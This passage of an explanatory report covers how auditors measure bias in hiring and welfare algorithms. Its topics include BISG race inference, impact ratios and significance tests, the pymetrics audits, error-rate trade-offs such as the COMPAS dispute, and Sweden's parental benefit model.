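Auditors could narrow the range with information they already have. The employer's records normally show whether the tool selected each unlabelled applicant. If it selected 25 of the 50 in the example, the worst case is that only the 25 rejected applicants belong to the group, which gives a ratio of 0.64. In the best case, only the 25 selected applicants belong to it, and the ratio is 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish these bounds, along with the selection rate of applicants who didn't disclose their group.

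### Inferring race from names and addresses

Asking people is the most direct way to learn their race, but many don't answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has this information for only about 6% of its US members. These members chose to answer a survey, so they may not be typical. When the researchers tried to correct for this statistically, they got the direction of a disparity right but had difficulty estimating its size.

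LinkedIn therefore estimates race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where members of each group live. The formula for the probability that a person belongs to group *r*, given surname *s* and location *g*, is:

*P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / [the sum of the same product over all groups]*

In a simplified example with two groups, half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. A neighbourhood is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 1 of every 100,000 white people. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%. In a neighbourhood where the two figures are reversed, the probability is 20%. If a Black applicant with that surname moved from the first neighbourhood to the second, their label in an audit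 could therefore change from "Black" to "white".

Researchers developed BISG to study disparities in health care. US regulators later used it to investigate lenders, which are generally not allowed to ask applicants their race except for mortgages. The method assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, for instance when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

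#### How often the labels are wrong

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested a version of BISG that also uses first names. It compared the method's most likely label with the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had reported. The label was correct for 81% of voters overall, but of the 433,825 Black voters, the method labelled 65% as Black and 32% as white.

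Such errors can make a biased tool look acceptable. If a tool selects 45% of the Black voters and 60% of the white voters in this sample, the true impact ratio between those two groups is 0.75. But each inferred group contains some people from the other. If the tool's choices are unrelated to who gets the wrong label, the inferred groups will have selection rates of about 48% and 58%, which raises the ratio to 0.83 and lets the tool pass the four-fifths rule.

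Errors in the inferred labels can also exaggerate a disparity. Xin and colleagues matched the voters with average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters', but with the inferred labels the difference was $3.42. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced the $2.66 difference to $1.71, but both the errors and the premiums depended on where people lived. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the inferred labels slightly understated the difference.

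The method mislabels some kinds of people more often than others. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on Florida voters in which BISG mislabelled 15.1% of people, often labelling members of racial minorities in affluent areas as white. It also almost never identified people in the "Other" category. Another study, of small-business lending, found that such errors biased the measured gap in loan approvals by up to 43%. An auditor can't fix this with one standard correction, because the size and direction of the error depend on the data.

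#### Probabilities instead of labels

An auditor can split each person across groups according to the estimated probability of belonging to each. An applicant with an 80% probability of being Black and a 20% probability of being white counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta instead assigned people to a race when the probability passed 50%, and warns that ignoring errors in such labels may understate disparities.

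*ℓBISG* (2026) notes that using probabilities can give unbiased estimates where fixed labels would not. But Xin and colleagues review research showing that probability-weighted estimates can also be too high or too low, particularly if the errors are related to the outcome. BISG also needs a table of surnames by race, which exists in few settings outside the US census. *ℓBISG* proposes a method that works without one.

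LinkedIn uses probabilities partly for privacy, to avoid storing a racial label for each member. One team holds the race estimates and another holds the product's results. Software matches the two sets in encrypted form, and the teams see only the totals. Osoba and colleagues have used the system on two of LinkedIn's ranking tools, so a large company can measure racial disparities without building a database of its users' race. The encryption doesn't make the race estimates more accurate.

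#### An audit with inferred labels

For audits under New York City's Local Law 144, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that "imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." This keeps BISG's errors out of the audit but leaves more applicants without group labels.

At least one published audit used inferred labels anyway. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) covers software that flags job applicants who may have cheated on a coding test. HackerRank used free software to infer the applicants' sex and race from their names, and BABL AI reviewed the results. BABL AI disclosed that the labels were inferred and wrote that the city would probably consider the records "test data". That reading is hard to reconcile with the city's answer, although BABL AI took no position on whether Local Law 144 covers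 the tool.

HackerRank's records ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so the newest were 17 months old when BABL AI signed its opinion in July 2024. The race of 1,053 applicants was unknown. The published impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.866, but it could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.02 if all 1,053 were Black. One of BABL AI's criteria requires the company to account for errors in inferred labels, but the published table gives no margin of error.

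The group data are also inconsistent. The table by race lists 1,070 Black applicants, while the table that combines race and sex lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women. The figures for white and Asian applicants appear to be swapped in one of the tables. In the first, the software cleared 77% of white applicants and 84% of Asian applicants, but in the second the rates are roughly the reverse, so a reader can't tell which group it flagged more often. These may be copying mistakes in the web version, but BABL AI marked every part of the audit "PASS".

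### EU rules on using sensitive data

In Europe, an auditor also needs a legal basis to process data on applicants' race. EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). Sex and age are not on the list, so comparing women with men raises fewer legal difficulties than comparing ethnic groups.

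The European Union's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added Article 4a to the AI Act to permit the use of special-category data for detecting and correcting bias. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy association IAPP. The AI Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, such as vendors of hiring software. Article 4a extends it to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to the regulation's preamble, users can introduce bias too, for example with tools that assess applications for public permits.

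The permission is exceptional and covers only what is "strictly necessary". The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and record why. It must limit reuse of the data, apply strong security such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and control and document who has access. It may not pass the data to other parties or let them see it. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026, while the law was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked for narrow limits and robust safeguards.

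The ban on access by other parties could complicate independent audits. A vendor may hold the scores while the employer holds the applicants' ethnicity data, and an outside auditor would normally want to see both. An employer could calculate the selection rates and give the auditor only the totals, but then the auditor couldn't check the individual records. Deleting the data also makes it harder to repeat the calculation later.

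Article 4a allows the newly covered organisations to test for bias but doesn't require them to. Providers of high-risk hiring software will have to test from December 2027. Until then, they may use sensitive data to prepare, but an employer that never asks applicants about their ethnicity doesn't have to start.

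## Calculating selection rates and impact ratios

Once an auditor knows each applicant's outcome and group, calculating the selection rates and impact ratios takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The results depend heavily on which applicants the auditor counts together and where the cut-off falls. The hiring software vendor pymetrics passed an outside audit, but researchers who later analysed its real recommendations found adverse impact in dozens of positions.

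### The ratio and the significance test

A group's selection rate is the number of its applicants whom the tool advances, divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

*impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group*

Suppose that 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 from X and 40 from Y. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, so the impact ratio for Y is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The tool would have had to advance 48 people from Y to reach that threshold.

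A low ratio can also be a matter of luck, so auditors often add a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap with what chance would produce. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, find adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96:

*z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]*

Here *s₁* is the selection rate of the most selected group and *s₂* is that of the group being checked. Their numbers of applicants are *n₁* and *n₂*, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The denominator is the gap that chance would typically produce if everyone were equally likely to be selected. In the example, *p* is 100/200, or 0.5, and the typical gap is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02), or 0.071. The actual gap of 0.2 is 2.8 times as large, so *z* is 2.8. A tool that gave both groups equal chances would produce a gap at least this wide about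 once in 200 tries, compared with once in 20 for a *z* of 1.96.

The ratio and the *z* value can point in different directions:

| Advanced from X | Advanced from Y | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| 30,000 of 50,000 | 29,500 of 50,000 | 0.98 | 3.2 |

With ten applicants per group, the gap could easily be due to chance. The gap with 50,000 per group almost certainly isn't, but it is only one percentage point. An auditor who requires both a low ratio and a high *z* would flag only the middle row. New York City's Local Law 144 requires the ratio but not a significance test, though readers can often run one from the published counts.

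### Tools that give scores

Many tools score applicants, and the employer decides how many to advance. For these tools, Local Law 144 replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

This works reasonably well if the employer advances about half its applicants. It can badly mislead if the employer advances only the top few, because a small difference in average scores becomes a large difference in who reaches the top. Suppose that 10,000 people from each of two groups apply. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but X's average is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), so the curves nearly coincide:

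| Applicants the employer advances | From X | From Y | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 5,398 | 4,602 | 0.85 |
| Top fifth | 2,279 | 1,721 | 0.76 |
| Top tenth | 1,174 | 826 | 0.70 |
| Top twentieth | 602 | 398 | 0.66 |
| Top hundredth | 126 | 74 | 0.59 |

The audit would report 0.85 in every case, even for an employer that interviews one applicant in a hundred. That figure can also be too low. If the employer rejected only the bottom tenth of applicants, the real ratio would be 0.96.

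Pymetrics usually sorted applicants into three tiers, with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles, and tested its models at both. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues retested one finished model at a range of cut-offs and found that it met the four-fifths rule up to the 80th percentile. An employer that used the model to pick the top 10% of applicants would have been outside that range. The sensible cut-off for an audit is the point where recruiters stop reading applications. If recruiters stop at different points, the auditor can publish the impact ratio at several cut-offs.

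### Small groups and combinations of race and sex

The ratio of 0.789 for Native American women in New York City's worked example could easily be due to chance. With 17 applicants in the group, *z* is below 1 however large the comparison group is. The city's 2% exemption therefore has some justification.

How much chance affects an impact ratio depends on the number of people in a group rather than its share of the data. Under a 2% minimum, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900 from a pool of 100,000 applicants. If the tool selected 38% of that group and half of a comparison group of 50,000, the ratio would be 0.76 and *z* would be about 10. In a pool of 300, the auditor would have to report a ratio for a group of six. A minimum number of people would exclude unreliable ratios better than a minimum percentage does.

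Combining race and sex creates more groups, and smaller ones, which lowers the ratios even when a tool is fair. Each ratio compares a group with whichever group did best, and with more groups, one of them is more likely to have done unusually well by luck. If a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of being selected and there are two groups of 50 people, the lower group's ratio would typically be about 0.85. With eight groups of 50, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.67.

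Ratios for the combinations are still worth calculating, but auditors should expect some to be low by chance and use a significance test that adjusts for the number of comparisons.

### Criticisms of the four-fifths rule

One weakness of the rule is that its result depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. If a tool advances 99% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.91, which passes. But the tool rejects 1% of the first group and 10% of the second, so members of the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected. This matters most for tools that reject few people, such as an initial screen for basic qualifications.

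A gap can also satisfy the four-fifths rule even when it is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. If a tool advances 600 of 1,000 people from one group and 490 of 1,000 from another, the impact ratio is 0.82 and *z* is 4.9. An employer that treats 0.8 as a pass mark would see no reason to investigate why 110 fewer people from the second group advanced.

The rule also does not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. With enough applicants, software that chose at random would usually pass. Wilson and colleagues note that relying on the rule may put compliance ahead of other ideas of fairness, such as whether a test predicts performance equally well for every group.

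The Justice Department objects to the legal consequences of a low ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that nearly every hiring practice disadvantages some group, and that the EEOC's guidelines therefore make employers justify almost everything they do. The guidelines require an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact to produce a validation study, with evidence that the process measures something relevant to the job. The opinion counts 34 essential items of documentation for one type of study, 19 for another and 25 for a third.

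Its main example of the pressure on employers is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The court held that this was itself racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

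*Ricci* is a good argument against discarding results merely because the ratio is low, but not against calculating the ratio. An employer can respond to a low ratio by checking whether the exam measures the right skills, or by discarding the results. The Office of Legal Counsel itself accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, and its opinion doesn't address disparate impact by age.

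#### Why employers still use it

The four-fifths rule is easy to calculate and explain, and it has had official backing since 1978, when the EEOC, the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the guidelines. Wilson and colleagues point out that considerable case law supports the measures used in hiring, which makes an audit easier to define.

A vendor may also see legal risk in doing more than regulators require. Pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of race and sex, but regulators did not recognise those combinations as separate groups. According to Wilson and colleagues, choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have given someone grounds to sue. The rule therefore limited how much fairness the company tested for, as well as setting a minimum.

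Employers have also based their compliance work on the four-fifths rule. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, a law firm's briefing, lists four-fifths calculations among the checks employers may now be tempted to cut back, and warns that less federal scrutiny does not remove the legal risk. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* adds that some state laws may still require employers to collect data on race and sex.

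The EEOC may rescind its version of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the federal agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. According to the EEOC's summary of the plan, other agencies could continue to interpret and apply the guidelines as before.

### How pooling hides a gap

Pooling one employer's jobs can hide a gap in the same way as pooling the records of several employers. Suppose that the tool in the first example also screens people for a second job, where it treats the two groups equally:

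| | X advanced | Y advanced | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Job 2 | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both jobs pooled | 360 of 600 | 340 of 600 | 0.94 | 1.2 |

When applicants for the two jobs are pooled, the tool passes the four-fifths rule and the significance test. But among applicants for job 1, those from group Y were a third less likely to advance than those from group X. The more applicants job 2 has, the closer the pooled ratio gets to 1.

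Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out completely in an average. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study by Bommasani and colleagues, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The average across both could look fair even though the tool steers Black applicants towards warehouse work.

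Pooling can also create a gap that no employer caused. Suppose 80% of applicants in each group advance for one job and 20% for another. If 100 people from X and 20 from Y apply for the first job, and 20 from X and 100 from Y apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 70% for X and 30% for Y. The ratio is 0.43, even though both groups have the same selection rate within each job. Auditors should therefore question a bad pooled ratio as much as a good one.

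Some pooling is unavoidable because a job with 12 applicants from one group won't produce a reliable ratio by itself. An auditor can publish separate results for every job with enough applicants and pool only the rest.

### The first audit of pymetrics

Pymetrics screened applicants with online games instead of résumés. In one version, applicants played 12 short games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current workers in that job play the same games. It then trained the model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database, and recommended applicants whose play resembled the workers'.

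This method could easily reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce, so pymetrics tested each model before releasing it. It ran the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex. If the model broke the four-fifths rule, pymetrics retrained it or abandoned it.

The Northeastern University team audited this process in the summer of 2020, with funding from pymetrics, and published the results in 2021. The researchers examined the code and records for seven completed models, and the data for one of them. Pymetrics had selected five at random from recent projects and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes.

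The researchers found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and didn't use race or sex to train the models. They also tried to trick it with manipulated employee data, but every attempt produced either a model that failed the bias test or one that pymetrics' software had corrected.

The software did not prevent a data scientist from uploading an untested model, but pymetrics used a checklist to guard against this. The data scientist answered more than 100 questions, giving actual figures such as pass rates, and a second data scientist reviewed the answers. The auditors considered this reasonable protection against carelessness and sabotage.

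The auditors also examined how pymetrics handled players who had skipped a game or part of one. Pymetrics filled in the missing data with typical values, and some racial groups had more missing data than others. The auditors tried other ways of filling it in for the model whose data they had, and the model still met the four-fifths rule at the cut-offs pymetrics used.

The contract with pymetrics excluded several important questions from the audit. The team agreed not to challenge the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and sex. It also didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, or audit the checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote in their report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that subject to those limits they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit".

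The weakest point was the bias group, because the auditors could not directly check whether the earlier players in it resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. If they didn't, a model could pass before release and then disadvantage a group of real applicants. The auditors recognised the problem, but took some reassurance from pymetrics' statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

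### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues could check this because pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Their agreement let pymetrics review the paper for confidential information but not block its findings.

Pooling all the applications confirmed what pymetrics had published. The tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and every racial group's ratio was above 0.8. The researchers consider this an improper or at least incomplete use of the EEOC's guidance, which is meant for finding discrimination by a single employer. They repeated the calculation for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race:

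| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction | Share of group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction is necessary because hundreds of tests will turn up some gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the results from least to most likely to be due to chance and sets stricter limits near the top of the list. With 100 tests, for example, the fifth result counts if chance would produce such a gap at most 0.25% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. On average, no more than 5% of the gaps the method accepts should be due to chance.

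The last column uses the positions that remained after the correction. Its percentages are higher than those in the previous column because some of these positions attracted many applicants. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

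Summaries of the study have mixed up some of these numbers. Stanford HAI gives 26% and 15% as shares of Black and Asian applicants, but they are shares of applications. In fact, 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) describes the 10.6% as a share of all jobs in the dataset, but it is 82 of the 772 tested. The study can't show how many untested positions had a gap.

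Even pooling only similar jobs hid most of the adverse impact. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although about one in six positions showed adverse impact after the correction. Architecture and engineering was the only job group where the overall ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8, and it had ten or fewer tested positions for each race.

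The gaps between women and men were much smaller. After the correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men. When race and sex were combined, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. The share of positions with adverse impact was slightly lower for Black women, at 8.5%. Part of the increase from 25.9% to 43.8% may come from comparing each group with the highest selection rate among a larger number of groups.

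#### How a passed audit and these results fit together

Wilson and colleagues found that pymetrics' code properly tested new models on a reference group. Bommasani and colleagues measured outcomes for actual applicants. A model can pass the test on the reference group and still have adverse impact if applicants differ from that group, a risk Wilson and colleagues had identified. The two studies also overlap only partly in time, so some of the positions with adverse impact may have used models older than the code Wilson and colleagues examined.

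If Pymetrics' later checks on live models worked as the company described, they should have flagged many of these positions. Neither study audited those checks. The company's published analysis reported only pooled results, which would not have revealed the problem.

Sarah Bana, a researcher on the 2026 study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected pymetrics' algorithms to exemplify best practice. She suspects that buyers who read that a product has been audited tend to take the result at face value.

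New York City's rules might not have revealed the disparities either. Bommasani and colleagues believe the city's worked example has auditors merge data from different positions and employers. On that reading, an employer using pymetrics could have published a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and complied with Local Law 144. They recommend that regulators require results for each position instead.

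#### The limits of the later study

Race was missing for about 60% of the applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their counts are too low because they couldn't count affected applicants who gave no race and had to leave out positions where too few applicants gave theirs. The counts probably are too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who withheld their race fared differently from those who gave it. Missing-data bounds address this problem.

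The researchers applied US standards to a worldwide dataset. Only 16% of the applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and London was the most common city. US employment law may not cover many of these positions, and American racial categories may not suit applicants in India or Britain.

They also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. A gap could partly reflect real differences in relevant skills, or it could come from games that have little to do with the work. The study found disparities that could justify an investigation, but it doesn't establish that any employer broke the law. It also doesn't show whether another model would have served employers equally well with a smaller gap.

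The data end with pymetrics' recommendations, so the researchers couldn't see who got an interview or a job. They treated "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is plausible for positions that received 2,404 applications on average, but some employers may have used the results differently. Pymetrics' game-based method also differs from résumé screening, so the percentages may not apply to other vendors.

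Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Lichtenberg. Bommasani and colleagues thank Christo Wilson, who led the first audit, for feedback on the new study, though the acknowledgement doesn't show whether Wilson agrees with it.

### Rejected by every employer

An impact ratio compares groups, so it can't show whether a tool keeps rejecting the same individuals. This can happen when many employers use one vendor. Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so someone who applied to a second company within that time was judged on the same results. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one would get the same score at the other.

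Bommasani and colleagues counted how many people pymetrics rejected from every position they applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. The tool rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions had been independent, roughly 3% (0.418⁴) would have been rejected from all four. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. That is only about 20 of 522 people, but for every number of applications the researchers compared, more people were rejected from every position than independent decisions would predict.

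Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess of such applicants in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive effect of relying on one vendor.

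The comparison is not decisive, because the earlier experiment's designers made the résumés equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Employers that judged candidates separately would still repeatedly reject weak ones. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the people pymetrics kept rejecting would have done the jobs well. Shared models and stored results clearly cause some repeated rejection, but the study can't determine how much they cause and how much comes from differences in ability.

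The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. Each of the 939 people in the results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Because people don't apply for every kind of job, the researchers also limited each person to jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. Under that limit, a person needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent of one another.

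An employer can't tell from its own records whether a tool rejects the same person everywhere they apply, because it sees only the applications it receives. The vendor can detect this because it holds each person's results for many employers. An auditor with access to the vendor's records could report how often it happens, alongside the impact ratios for each job.

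## Comparing errors between groups

Impact ratios don't show whether a tool selects the right people, and hiring records rarely do either. Other predictions are easier to check. A welfare agency can investigate a claim that its software flagged, and a court can look up whether police arrested a released defendant again. Auditors can then compare the system's mistakes between groups. But they can measure mistakes in several ways, and a system that looks fair on one measure can look badly biased on another.

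### Four error metrics

Take the welfare agency from the confusion matrix, whose software flagged 160 of 1,000 claims. An auditor can describe its mistakes in three ways:

| Metric | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of valid claims that the software flagged | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| False negative rate | Share of irregular claims that the software missed | 30 of 100 (30%) |
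| Precision | Share of flags that were correct | 70 of 160 (44%) |

If precision is the same in every group, the system satisfies predictive parity.

Calibration is a similar condition for systems that give risk scores. If a calibrated system gives some claimants a 30% risk, about 30% of those in each group turn out to have irregular claims. Every other score matches the actual rate in each group in the same way.

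Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated system can still fail predictive parity once someone sets a threshold. Suppose an agency flags everyone with a score of at least 50%, and the only scores that high are 50% and 90%. Because the system is calibrated, flags are correct for half the people who score 50% and for 90% of those who score 90%, whichever group they belong to. The agency flags 200 people in each group. In the first group, 100 people have each score, so 140 flags are correct (70%). In the second, 180 people score 50% and 20 score 90%, so only 108 flags are correct (54%).

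The metrics also require different data. An agency that investigates only flagged claims can calculate its precision but not the other two rates, because it doesn't know how many unflagged claims were irregular. To estimate that number, it would have to investigate a random sample of all claims, which would take staff away from the suspicious ones.

### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose a tool checks 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 20% of people have irregular claims, compared with 40% in group B. The tool catches 75% of the irregular claims in both groups, and 60% of its flags are correct in both:

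| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims | 200 | 400 |
| Irregular claims caught | 150 | 300 |
| Total flags | 250 | 500 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 200 |
| Valid claims | 800 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 33.3% |

The tool satisfies predictive parity and misses the same share of irregular claims in each group. But it is 2.7 times as likely to flag a person with a valid claim in group B as in group A. Group B has more irregular claims, so the tool flags more people there, and 40% of those flags are wrong. Group B also has fewer people with valid claims, so the wrong flags affect a larger share of them.

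Chouldechova gives the general formula, in which *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that really are true cases:

*false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)*

For group A this is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5%. For group B the first term rises to 0.667 and the other two stay the same, which gives 33.3%. If two groups have different base rates, at least one of the other quantities must also differ.

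To match group A's false positive rate of 12.5%, an agency would have to cut wrong flags in group B from 200 to 75. If the tool still caught 300 irregular claims there, its precision in group B would be 80%, so a flag would be more reliable than in group A. If precision stayed at 60%, the tool could make only about 112 correct flags and would miss 72% of group B's irregular claims.

### COMPAS and the two theorems

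Researchers worked out these conflicts during a dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the software's developer, replied that the ratings satisfied predictive parity.

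Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones had reoffended within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. With any cut-off of four or higher, a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, but the error rates differed. Critics said ProPublica's cut-off was too low and suggested seven, but the error rates still differed at that cut-off.

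Chouldechova proved that if a tool satisfies predictive parity at some threshold and base rates differ between groups, it can't have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at that threshold. The one exception is a tool whose flags are all correct, since its false positive rate is zero in every group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without any threshold. They set three conditions:

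- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who are not true cases have the same average score in each group.
- People who are true cases have the same average score in each group.

A system can meet all three only if it predicts every case perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. This holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

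For example, suppose a calibrated system scores each person's chance of having an invalid claim as either 10% or 60%. In a group of 1,000 where 20% of claims are invalid, it must give 200 people the higher score. In a group of the same size where 40% are invalid, it must give 600 people that score. People with valid claims then have an average score of 15% in the first group and 30% in the second, although they have done nothing to deserve the difference.

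The theorems don't justify every gap in error rates. They don't apply when the base rates are equal, and even when base rates differ, a more accurate tool can harm fewer people. If the precision in the first example rose from 60% to 90%, the false positive rate would fall to 5.6% in group B and 2.1% in the other group. Group B's rate would still be 2.7 times as high, but the tool would wrongly flag 33 people in group B instead of 200.

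#### What each side has in its favour

Kleinberg and colleagues explain that without calibration, a score of 60% could mean a higher risk in one group than in another, which would give a caseworker a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

Unequal precision can also reveal that someone acts on weaker evidence against one group. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, cites a study of police decisions in suspected drug offences. Because no crime had occurred, police and prosecutors closed about 30% of cases against suspects whose mothers were born in Africa or south-west Asia, compared with about 15% where the mother was born in a Nordic country.

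False positive rates are worth comparing because false positives harm people who did nothing wrong. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence, the average extra punishment for people who would not have reoffended depends directly on their group's false positive rate. Likewise, if every flag on a benefits claim delayed payment by 12 weeks, people with valid claims would wait an average of 1.5 extra weeks in group A and four in group B.

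### Sweden's parental benefit model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays a temporary parental allowance to parents who miss work to care for a sick child. For years, it used a machine-learning model to score applicants and investigated those with the highest scores. Base rates can't explain how the model treated women.

In 2018 ISF, the body that supervises the agency, concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected that conclusion and questioned ISF's method. It later refused to give the underlying data to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. ISF had the same data and released it under Sweden's freedom-of-information law.

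#### What the 2017 data showed

The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, and recorded whether investigators found a mistake in each application. The model had flagged 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random sample makes the data especially useful because it shows how often each group made mistakes, regardless of whom the model flagged.

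Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* gives these comparisons:

| Groups compared | How much likelier the model was to select the first group | How much likelier it was to flag people in the first group who had made no mistake | Whose flags were more often correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More than 1.5 times | More than 1.7 times | Men's, by a factor of 1.08 |
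| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | Foreign background, by a factor of 1.20 |
| No degree and degree | 3.3 times | More than 3 times | No degree, by a factor of 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 3 times | More than 3 times | Below the median, by a factor of 1.09 |

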